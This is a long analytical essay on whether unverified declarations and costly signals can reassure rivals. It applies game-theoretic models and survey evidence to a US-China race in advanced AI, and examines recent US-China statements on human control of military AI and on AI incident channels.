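*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments that asked members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a signal of Iran's intentions. The respondents who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signal widened the disagreement between trusting and suspicious respondents. The paper attributes this to motivated skepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and dismiss evidence that doesn't.

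A widening gap can also arise without any bias. Suppose two people see the same gesture, and both think a peaceful state is twice as likely to make it as a hostile one. By Bayes' rule, someone who was 60 percent sure the state was peaceful should become 75 percent sure, while someone who was 10 percent sure should become only 18 percent sure. The gap grows from 50 points to 57. Motivated skepticism would widen it further. Either way, the suspicious officials who most need persuading are likely to change their minds least.

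*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found a related imbalance in how people read troop movements. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not take the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. This may be partly reasonable, since a government can usually send withdrawn troops back. Still, it suggests that such an audience might not have been convinced in 1988 if Gorbachev had pulled out his tank divisions, let alone if he had only announced it.

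This imbalance supports the view that disclosure can make a rivalry more dangerous. Suppose a rival estimates that a state has 400 missile launchers, and the true number, which the state publishes honestly, is equally likely to be 300 or 500. If the rival fully believes a declaration of 500 but moves only a quarter of the way toward a declaration of 300, its estimate will be either 500 or 375. The average estimate is then about 438, even though the average truth is still 400. Across many such states, honest disclosure would frighten rivals more than silence would, even if it revealed nothing that could help an attacker.

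### Who punishes a broken assurance

The reputation argument holds only if someone thinks less of a state that breaks its word. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested this with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. They read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup sometime in the 2030s. Half also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Respondents then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

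Learning of the broken commitment lowered China's score by 0.40 and the share of people inclined to believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's score fell by only 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share by 5 points, which could be chance. The buildup was the same in both versions, so the drop reflects the broken commitment rather than the buildup.

States mostly address their reassurances to rivals, so a heavier penalty for rivals supports the view that lying has serious consequences. But the penalty was mainly a loss of belief in the country's commitments. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the country's new policy, wanted to work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a clear drop, and China did not suffer measurably more than Japan on any of them. Respondents who no longer believed a country's commitments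 were often still willing to cooperate with it, as the American and British governments were with Gorbachev after they learned about his biological weapons.

Evidence that citizens punish their own leaders is less settled. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, a 2015 survey experiment, found that Americans disapproved more of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Quek found something similar in 2017. Takei and Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment but could not reproduce its result, so the penalty may depend on the time and the issue.

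### Nuclear programs and former rebels

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer governments' beliefs from their actions. In a conference paper, *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) applied this approach to states that had plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Such plants can supply power stations or bombs, so other governments have to guess their purpose. Fuhrmann examined military disputes from 1945 to 2000, reasoning that neighbors and major powers would be more likely to threaten or attack a state if they suspected it wanted a bomb.

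Three costly signals might have influenced their suspicions: a public statement that the state would build a bomb, ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and large investments in nuclear power. Fuhrmann compared the effect of these signals with that of having a former rebel as leader, since other governments tend to see former rebels as aggressive and willing to take risks.

| | Risk of being targeted, simple comparison | After accounting for other differences |
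|---|---|---|
| Said it would build a bomb | About double | No clear effect |
| Ratified the treaty | About 40% lower | No clear effect |
| Invested heavily in nuclear power | Nearly 30% lower | No clear effect |
| Led by a former rebel | Three times as high | 67% higher |

Fuhrmann concludes that governments judged a nuclear program by who was in charge and not by signals, but the figures don't fully support this. The estimate for the treaty is consistent with anything from a 45 percent cut in the odds of a dispute to a 60 percent increase. The effect of statements about building a bomb is also uncertain, and may be as large as the effect of having a rebel leader. A government could also believe a signal and still start a dispute over something else.

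Among pairs of established rivals, the leader's background made no clear difference either. Reassurance matters most for these pairs, but by that stage a rival may already have made up its mind. Fuhrmann didn't test a plain assurance that a program is peaceful, reasoning that every state would give one whatever it was planning. This is the skeptics' pooling argument, and nothing in the paper contradicts it.

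### From participants to governments

The stakes in these studies were tiny, which probably makes cheap talk look more useful than it would be between armed rivals. A player in Yoder and Haynes's game could win at most a dollar in the second round, and the survey respondents risked nothing. Some people who won't lie for a dollar might lie to protect their country, so the surprising honesty in Cai and Wang's game is probably the finding least likely to hold for governments. Larger stakes may also make trust harder, since benign players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment became less willing to cooperate as the first round grew more valuable.

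The evidence is less clear on whether officials reason differently from students. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which military officers and undergraduates made different choices and handled uncertainty differently. They suspect that policymakers are more rational than students, in which case real reassurance might work better than it did at Purdue. But Quek cites a study in which a group of political elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did. More careful receivers would be quicker to recognize an honest gesture, but also quicker to see that anyone could have made a cheap-talk declaration.

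One-off play makes the reputation view especially hard to test. Yoder and Haynes changed the pairs after every game, so no participant could build a reputation for honesty, and the surveys asked about a single imagined event. Tingley and Walter's defenders did face a series of challengers, and their costless threats worked best early on, before challengers had seen much of their behavior. A rivalry between states may last for decades, which gives each government far more evidence about the other than any participant had.

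None of these studies asked anyone to judge a declared arsenal. Cai and Wang came closest, with a sender who knew a number and wanted the receiver to think it was higher. But their receivers knew which way the sender wanted to mislead them and by how much, had no estimate of their own to compare with the message, and couldn't punish a lie after discovering it. A government reading a rival's warhead count usually doesn't know which way or how far the rival wants to mislead it, but has some estimate of its own and some way to punish a lie.

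## Whether the prize in an AI race is too large for words to reassure

Participants in the experiments played for small prizes. The prize in a race to build powerful AI might be very large. Some people expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Whether words can reassure anyone in such a race depends on how much a state would gain by winning alone, because that gain determines whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma.

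### The stag hunt reading

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race is a stag hunt. Like advocates of racing, they assume that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

They then argue that the same assumptions make winning dangerous. A rival that saw the advantage coming would have reason to attack the leader's data centers first. AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. And the AI would have to improve very quickly to give one state such a lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage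 over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which could end democracy there.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will, compared with 87.5 percent in Aumann's game. Katzke and Futerman therefore think even quite poor verification could be enough. They regard a public statement as a weak commitment, since a state that breaks it risks little more than its credibility. But even a weak commitment may be enough if it only has to make the rival more than about 11 percent sure that the state will hold back.

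The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before holding back itself. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough for it to do so.

In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it would consider equally disastrous. A government that cares only about survival would take the smaller risk and build it. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building it was below 10 percent, so a believable Chinese assurance could prevent this race.

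Some leaders of the AI race have described stag hunt preferences. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Their statements were cheap talk, and both men run companies rather than countries.

Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could trust each other once each had shown it was rational. This seems too optimistic. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, two states that are almost certain of each other's good motives can still arm out of fear, and Yoder and Haynes's benign players often defected when cooperating would have left them better off.

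### The prisoner's dilemma reading

The stag hunt reading depends heavily on the assumption that states want only to survive. In the example with China, the United States values controlling a superintelligence no more than a world in which nobody has one. Advocates of an American project often want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," which a Chinese official would hardly read as a wish only to survive.

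Suppose a state values its present security at 100, any disaster at 0, and winning the race safely at 100 plus a prize. If the chance that winning ends in disaster is *d*, the state will race even against a rival it fully trusts when the prize exceeds 100*d* / (1 − *d*).

| Chance that winning ends in disaster | Prize above which the state races whatever its rival does |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 30% | 43 |
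| 50% | 100 |
| 80% | 400 |

With the 10 percent risk in Katzke and Futerman's example, a prize worth only about a ninth of the state's present security turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. They could reply that 10 percent covers only loss of control, and adding the risks of war and tyranny would make *d* much higher. They also argue that the prize and the danger rise together, because both depend on how powerful the AI is. But a government that trusted its engineers and expected to deter an attack would expect a large prize at little risk.

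It also matters who bears the danger. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a market in which AI gets cheaper at doing tasks faster than people get better at checking its work. A company that deploys unchecked AI systems keeps the profits, while much of the hidden risk falls on everyone else. Deploying them is therefore "privately rational" for each company, even if all of them would be better off with more checking. Two governments would be in the same position if each kept the benefits of its own AI and shared the risks with the rest of the world. Catalini and colleagues propose making companies liable for the harm they cause, but no authority could easily impose liability on the United States and China.

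*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though each expects to lose by it, because coming second would be worse. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. But this depends on what happens if nobody deploys. Suppose that deploying first is worth −5, coming second is worth −20, and a world without AGI is worth 0. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would then hold back too. The race would be a stag hunt in which each side fears that the other will deploy, and a pause could work without changing the payoffs.

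The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks is also skeptical of trust. Patell and Guest quote an article in which he and a co-author wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them." With other co-authors, Hendrycks has proposed that countries preserve a balance of AI capabilities and threaten to sabotage rivals' data centers. A state might prefer mutual restraint and still be unable to trust its rival, so his skepticism doesn't depend on the race being a prisoner's dilemma. The threat of sabotage could help whether or not it is one, because the threat makes racing alone less rewarding.

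*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors cooperation but accepts part of the case for racing. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage and countries couldn't agree to cooperate, racing would be one of the few ways for a country to protect itself. Deterrence would be another, though perhaps only a temporary one. The paper's case for cooperation therefore depends on verification and enforcement.

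### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Patell and Guest define "trampling" as using a decisive advantage to threaten rivals' survival as states. They mainly worry that a rival afraid of being trampled by the United States might start a preventive war, but they note that the same fear could also drive it to develop AI recklessly to keep up.

Their model has three steps:

1. The leading state, which is either restrained or aggressive, chooses a signal. Only the leading state knows which type it is.
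2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
3. If there is no war, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and decides whether to trample the rival.

The model requires only that trampling be worse for the rival than war and that it benefit an aggressive state. Suppose, for example, that each side loses 10 in a war, the rival loses 100 if it is trampled, and trampling gains an aggressive state 50 and a restrained state nothing. Peace is worth 0 to both sides. Without a signal, the rival attacks if it believes there is more than a 10 percent chance that the leading state will trample it.

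The leading state could try to earn trust through a sunk cost, perhaps by spending heavily on something of no military use. A restrained state would pay up to 10, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive state would pay up to 60, because trust would save it from the war and let it gain 50 by trampling. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive state would therefore also deter a restrained one. This is the reverse of the earlier mobilization example, in which the signal was too costly for the bluffer.

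Installment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive state can keep bearing them until it has its advantage and then dominate its rival anyway.

A pledge that ties the state's hands is more promising, because an honest state loses nothing by making it. An aggressive state will keep it only if the penalty for breaking it is at least 50, the amount it would gain by trampling. Both types then make the pledge and keep it, so the rival can't tell which type it faces but no longer needs to know.

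A pledge could also separate the two types in the odd case where the aggressive state so fears leaving its lead unused that it would rather fight a war now than promise restraint and keep the promise. It might fear this because its rival could catch up. With these numbers, the penalty would also have to be at least 60.

It is hard to see where such a large penalty would come from. Other governments can usually punish a state that breaks its word because it will need their cooperation later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not. The honesty condition for a lie that exposure cannot undo, *pL* ≥ *g*, is then hard to meet, because the penalty shrinks when the gain is largest. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but they doubt it would be enough.

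### Leaving a deposit

Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a state that builds them recovers part of the expense if it fights. Patell and Guest reverse this, so that the state recovers the cost if it shows restraint. It could hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the state didn't override anyone's interests.

The deposit has to be worth at least 50 in the example, like the penalty for a broken pledge. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments wanting to punish the state. However, in Patell and Guest's payoffs, the leading state also loses its deposit if the rival attacks, so an honest state that wasn't sure of being believed would take a considerable risk by making a deposit.

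Returning the deposit on a fixed date creates another problem, because the United States could wait until then and overpower its rivals the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing computer chips permanently in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could go on using the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Alternatively, the third party could return the deposit some years after the United States reached a certain level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

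An aggressive state might also use its new power to take the deposit back. The third party could guard against this by destroying the assets as soon as trampling began, which would force the United States to attack two targets at once. Patell and Guest admit that this arrangement is far outside normal national security policy and that the United States seems very unlikely to agree to it today.

They also consider ways to make trampling impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These would be more reassuring than a penalty, but rivals would have to be sure that the United States had no other powerful AI systems hidden. A declaration alone would do little to reassure them, because a state with a hidden system would also deny having one.

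### Changes in power and changes of mind

Two problems make these signals weaker than they would be in an ordinary rivalry. Patell and Guest call them the power-shift and type-shift problems.

The power-shift problem is that a signal has to remain convincing after AI has made the state much stronger. How the United States behaves while other countries can resist it may be weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't. A deposit would also matter less in a larger economy. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, losing $1 trillion would matter about as much as losing $100 billion does now. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI couldn't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures.

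The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. An election may bring in more aggressive leaders, or the current ones may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. Suppose a rival is certain that the United States is restrained today but sees a chance *p* that it will turn aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. The rival will refrain from attacking only if *p* is no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from being trampled, which is 10 percent in the example. If the chance of a change is 3 percent a year, the cumulative chance passes 10 percent in the fourth year.

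A change of type can also undermine a pledge that ties the state's hands, as Patell and Guest say, but not every such pledge. A penalty of more than 50 would still deter a state that became aggressive later, as long as the state gained no more than 50 by trampling. The pledge fails if the new leaders value domination more than the old ones would have. A declaration of peaceful intentions has no such protection, because it works only by showing what the current leaders want.

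Frequent diplomacy can help when a government's type changes, since repeated assurances give its rivals newer evidence. Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard example of cheap talk, but they think consistent statements over a long period still have some value. They expect that value to be lowest when the stakes are highest.

### Why doubt makes assurance easier

The example so far assumes that the United States will certainly gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think this is the hardest case and an unrealistic one. Rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, especially against countries with nuclear weapons, or that the United States would get it. They may also think it would be temporary, in which case American restraint would have to last only until they caught up.

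The rival in the example attacks if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the United States will trample it. That chance is the product of the chances that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would be the one to get it, and that the United States would abuse it. If the rival puts the first two at 50 percent each, it can tolerate a 40 percent chance of abuse.

The last column of the table shows how common false assurances could be without causing a war. It assumes that the rival initially thinks the United States is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, and that a restrained United States would always give an assurance.

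| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the United States would get it | Chance of abuse the rival can tolerate | Share of aggressive states that could give a false assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 30% | 30% | Any | No assurance needed |

In the first row, an assurance prevents war only if nearly nine in ten aggressive states would be unwilling to lie, while in the third, one in three is enough. Assurances could therefore matter most in the middle rows, where the rival is worried but not convinced that disaster is coming. But the rival's doubt doesn't make an aggressive state more honest, so if such a state loses nothing by lying, the assurance is uninformative in every row.

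An assurance could also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could promise to use new AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression, but they warn that the promise might convince rivals that such weapons are coming. A rival in the third row might then move to the second and become less tolerant, even if it believed the promise.

### A race that the rival cannot see

Patell and Guest's rival decides only once, but in a real race each side can speed up or slow down as it watches the other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two AI companies that choose how fast to advance, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing means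 always advancing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety research.

A company's own progress raises its profits at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate *β*. If both companies advance together, each one's profits grow at *α* − *β*. Suppose for simplicity that the risk of disaster, *λ*, doesn't depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. If the companies start level with safety research and can see each other's progress immediately, the outcome depends on *λ*.

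| Risk of disaster | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race, and both prefer racing to pacing |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't |

The middle row is essentially a stag hunt, since both companies prefer pacing but each will race if the other does. No row is a prisoner's dilemma, because a company can't get far enough ahead before its rival responds to benefit from being the only one to race.

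That changes if companies can hide their progress. If an AI system stays secret inside a company for some time before its release, a company that is supposed to be pacing can race for that long before its rival notices. By the time the rival starts racing, the first company has a lead that the rival can't close. Fudenberg and Koh show that in the middle row pacing remains an equilibrium only if this lag is short enough. Below the lower limit pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag is, and above the upper limit it is one regardless of the lag.

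The longest workable lag depends on the prize. In the table, safety research advances at half speed and companies discount future profits by 30 percent a year. For the smaller prize, *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. For the larger prize, *α* is 1.2 and *β* is 1.0, so advancing together is worth the same as with the smaller prize, but getting ahead is worth much more. The rates are invented to illustrate Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

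| Yearly risk of disaster, *λ* | Longest lag with the smaller prize | Longest lag with the larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.15 | 15 months | 6 months |
| 0.20 | 35 months | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 66 months | 16 months |

Restraint is therefore still possible with a larger prize in this model, but each side has to detect the other's cheating sooner. If detection took a year, pacing would be sustainable in every row but the first with the smaller prize, and only in the last row with the larger one.

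Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company that keeps level with safety research gives up less growth when that research moves quickly. In the earlier table of prizes, by contrast, a safer technology made racing more attractive.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal work. An unchecked declaration wouldn't shorten it, because a company that was secretly racing would declare that it was pacing. Its rival would still have to wait for evidence.

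The model's players are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies pace because each fears that its rival will start racing once it detects cheating. That threat might not deter a state, because a state that gained a decisive advantage before it was caught would have nothing to fear from a rival that started racing afterwards. For states to pace, the detection lag would therefore also have to be shorter than the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage, however high the risk of disaster.

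### Stopping on an agreed date

In their companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly each side has to learn that the other has stopped for good. In their model, each side thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. In one version, any side that would ever stop prefers to stop immediately if the other does too.

The results depend on how likely each side thinks it is that the other is willing to stop. With the numerical example's values and an average delay of two periods before the news arrives, both sides race until disaster if that likelihood is below about 9 percent. Between about 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop at once, or neither may ever stop. Above 17 percent, stopping first starts to look worthwhile, and two willing sides become less likely to race forever as the likelihood rises. At 50 percent, their chance of racing forever is at most about 4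 percent.

Cheap talk might be useful in the middle range, where both sides are willing to stop on a known date but neither will stop first. Somebody has to name the date, and a free announcement could do that without proving anything about motives. Either side could still ignore it, and racing would remain an equilibrium.

Faster news of whether the rival has stopped can make it harder for both sides to stop. It makes stopping first less dangerous, but it also means a side loses less by racing on until it sees the rival stop. If each side waits for the other, neither stops. In the example, suppose each side sees about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. Stopping together is possible when news takes three periods on average, impossible when the average delay is between about 2.3 and 0.6 periods, and possible again when the delay is shorter than that. This pattern appears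 only when trust is very low, between about 7 and 12 percent, but two hostile governments may trust each other that little.

### What an unchecked declaration would need

An unchecked declaration can matter in an AI race only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. A declaration can't create that preference, and it can't do much if either government strongly suspects that the other lacks it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk was most useful when *µ*, the gain from being the only one to arm, was tiny. If winning the AI race gave a decisive advantage, *µ* would be very large.

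The government hearing the declaration would also have to be close to changing its mind. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and would hold back if it thought the chance was below 10 percent. Suppose China would certainly declare that it had no such project if that were true. The declaration would then be enough to make the United States hold back only if the chance of China making the same claim while running a project were below about 44 percent.

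More than half of the potential liars would therefore have to be deterred, which requires a good chance of exposure. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide because it would need enormous data centers visible to satellites. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power. Even now, it is easier to detect a data center by satellite than to learn what the AI inside it can do. So a declaration that a state had not built certain facilities would be easier to disprove than one about the abilities of its AI.

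A declaration that revealed how advanced a state's AI was might also show a rival that the two states were nearly level, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can lead both to neglect safety. Declaring only that the state had no superintelligence project would reveal less.

Finally, exposure would have to come before the liar had gained a decisive advantage. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that governments' gains from a false denial are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that the penalty is 4. If exposure cancels the gain, a 58 percent chance of exposure would deter the required share of would-be liars. If the gains run from 0 to 100, the chance has to be about 93 percent. If exposure comes only after the liar has secured its gain, even certain exposure isn't enough in either case.

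## What the United States and China have declared about AI without checks

At summits since 2024, the United States and China have made several public statements about how people should control AI and how the two governments will discuss it. There are no inspections or agreed monitoring to verify them. The statements are mostly principles and plans for further talks, so they are closer to promises than to declared totals.

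### From human control to an incident channel

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." A government could let AI interpret radar signals, choose targets and recommend a launch, and still keep this promise as long as a person gave the final order. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the agreement an important point of convergence and also saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

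Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had agreed to open a dialogue on it. China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

The details came when Xi visited Washington in September. Both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Bessent had said the aim was "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

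The Chinese and American written accounts differ slightly. China's list, given in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the next exchange in November and calls the technology AI throughout. The American version puts the exchange "by November 2026" and gives its subject as "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

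### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

A larger difference appeared in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and in a television interview the next day, Bessent described a new agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length. China's account is in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

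| | Bessent's account | China's written account |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the position | Trump and Xi agreed on it | Xi stated it |
| What it covers | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| What it requires | A human must be involved | AI must always remain under human control |
| What Trump said about AI | He agreed with Xi | Nothing |

No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement Bessent described. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two leaders took contrasting positions, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

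Perhaps the leaders made an oral agreement that China preferred not to publish, or perhaps Bessent reported a general remark by Xi as something more definite. China's silence is some evidence for the second explanation, especially since China had confirmed Bessent's report in May. Suppose a reader was 80 percent sure that the leaders had made the agreement, and thought that if they had, there was a 70 percent chance China's written account would include something this important. After reading an account without it, the reader should be about 55 percent sure.

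Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." An air defense system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither version defines "involved," which could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer approves an operation once and lets the software choose targets for a week. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

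Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University had warned about this problem before the September summit, urging the two countries to adopt a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that they couldn't use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. Without a shared definition, the skeptics' pooling argument easily applies. A state that wants a person to approve every shot and a state that wants almost none of its weapons to require approval can both endorse human control and believe they are telling the truth.

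On Monday of the same week, however, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said competition wouldn't affect the agreement on military AI, but he also called an American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. An official in Beijing would probably give more weight to the restrictions, which took effort to impose and did harm, than to a remark in a television interview.

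### Published totals and what they count

The AI provisions from these summits contain no numbers. Governments have published some totals related to AI, but for other audiences and with definitions that make them hard to use.

China's industry ministry put the country's total computing power at 230 exaflops at the end of 2023, including 70 exaflops suited to AI. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. This declaration is an aggregate, not a count of military computing power, and the ministry wasn't mainly trying to reassure the United States. The government had set a target of more than 300 exaflops for 2025, so officials had reason to report rapid growth.

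Declared totals of computing power are also hard to compare unless both sides count at the same numerical precision. An AI chip can do more than ten times as many calculations per second at low precision as at high precision, so two honest governments with identical chips could publish very different totals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact likewise published very different artillery totals when they counted by different rules.

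The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Defense Department had at least 685 AI projects in April 2021. The count excluded classified projects, which a rival would most want to know about. A project can be anything from software that predicts when a truck needs repair to software that guides a weapon, so the total is a poor measure of military strength.

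To declare a total for its military AI systems, a country would have to define what counts as one system, which it wouldn't have to do for warheads. If an army installs one program on 5,000 drones, it could report one system or 5,000. It could also replace the program overnight with a far more capable one without changing the total.

### Fewer accidents in the same race

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures that might make accidental escalation less likely. She argues that they shouldn't be mistaken for arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or provide for enforcement or verification.

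This is a more modest goal than reassurance. China doesn't have to think the United States means well to want a call when an American AI system attacks a Chinese network by mistake. Lonergan describes two governments that compete fiercely but share some fears. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Yet in 2021 China warned in an official paper that military AI could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Neither government would gain from a war that began with a software fault, and cheap talk can be informative only when interests overlap in this way.

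But a call to explain an incident is still cheap talk. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 serious incidents are accidents and the other 20 are deliberate attacks. If every attacker also calls to say it was an accident, the victim's estimate of the chance of an accident stays at 80 percent after the call. If only half of them do, because the others want the victim to know who attacked and why, the estimate rises to 89 percent.

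The timing of a call may be more informative than its content. If a state reports its runaway system before the other side notices, the other side has time to disconnect its networks. A deliberate attacker would rarely call early, because it would lose much of the benefit of its attack. An early warning could therefore be a costly signal that an incident was an accident, even though a call by itself is cheap talk. This works only if the state quickly learns that its own system has gone wrong.

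The main practical objection to the channel is that it may be too slow. Jiang proposed a dedicated military hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate faster than people could intervene. For example, one side might mistake the other's defensive AI response to suspicious activity for an attack. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline works well. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and Freeman thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A channel this slow couldn't stop an exchange that lasts minutes, though it might prevent a planned retaliation a week later.

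Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend that the two countries meet regularly so that the channel exists before a crisis. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They find that the two countries can sustain such talks when the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in them.

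Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists perhaps the most promising subject for early cooperation. Signaling theory gives a reason to agree. A government that warns its rival about a terrorist group's cyberattack tool usually wants the rival to believe the truth and act on it. It has much less reason to be frank about its own tools, and its rival knows this. Confidence-building statements should therefore be more credible when they concern third parties than when they concern the two governments' own weapons.

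### Putting a price on the promise

In a 2023 CSET policy brief, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner want governments to face political, reputational or financial consequences if they don't do what they say they will.

By this standard, the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons is better than the one Bessent described. Biden and Xi both endorsed it, and the White House published the wording, so it would be clear which promise a government had broken. But a violation is very unlikely to be exposed, because outsiders can't observe how much a government relies on AI when it decides whether to launch. Biden also left office two months later. If foreign governments hold leaders rather than countries responsible for their promises, his successor would lose little by abandoning this one.

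China has very little at stake in the Shenzhen agreement, because a state can't easily lose its reputation for honesty by breaking a promise it never acknowledged making. The United States has a little more at stake, since one of its senior officials announced the agreement and called it a major achievement. But the wording is loose enough for the administration to claim that almost any weapon complied.

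CSET's brief suggests costlier ways to support such a statement, using the four kinds of cost that Quek tested. A government could make public commitments, build facilities for testing AI (a sunk cost), submit to continuing checks on its AI systems or on how its data centers use their chips (installment costs), or invest in models that are easier to interpret (a reducible cost).

These measures would address different fears. Test facilities could reassure a rival that feared an accident, because a careful government would spend more on testing than a careless one. They would do little to reassure a rival that feared an attack, because an aggressive government also wants weapons that work. Accounting for chips is more promising against the fear of attack, because an honest government would give up some secrecy, but an aggressive one might lose the chance to run a secret project.

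A signal can also harm its sender in ways nobody intended. When American officials promote "democratic AI," they may alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Companies make signals harder to interpret, because they do much of the innovating and may have different interests from their governments. If the American government said it was holding back on military AI in the same week that a large American company announced a new model for the armed forces, Chinese officials would have to decide which message to believe, and might wrongly conclude that the government had arranged both.

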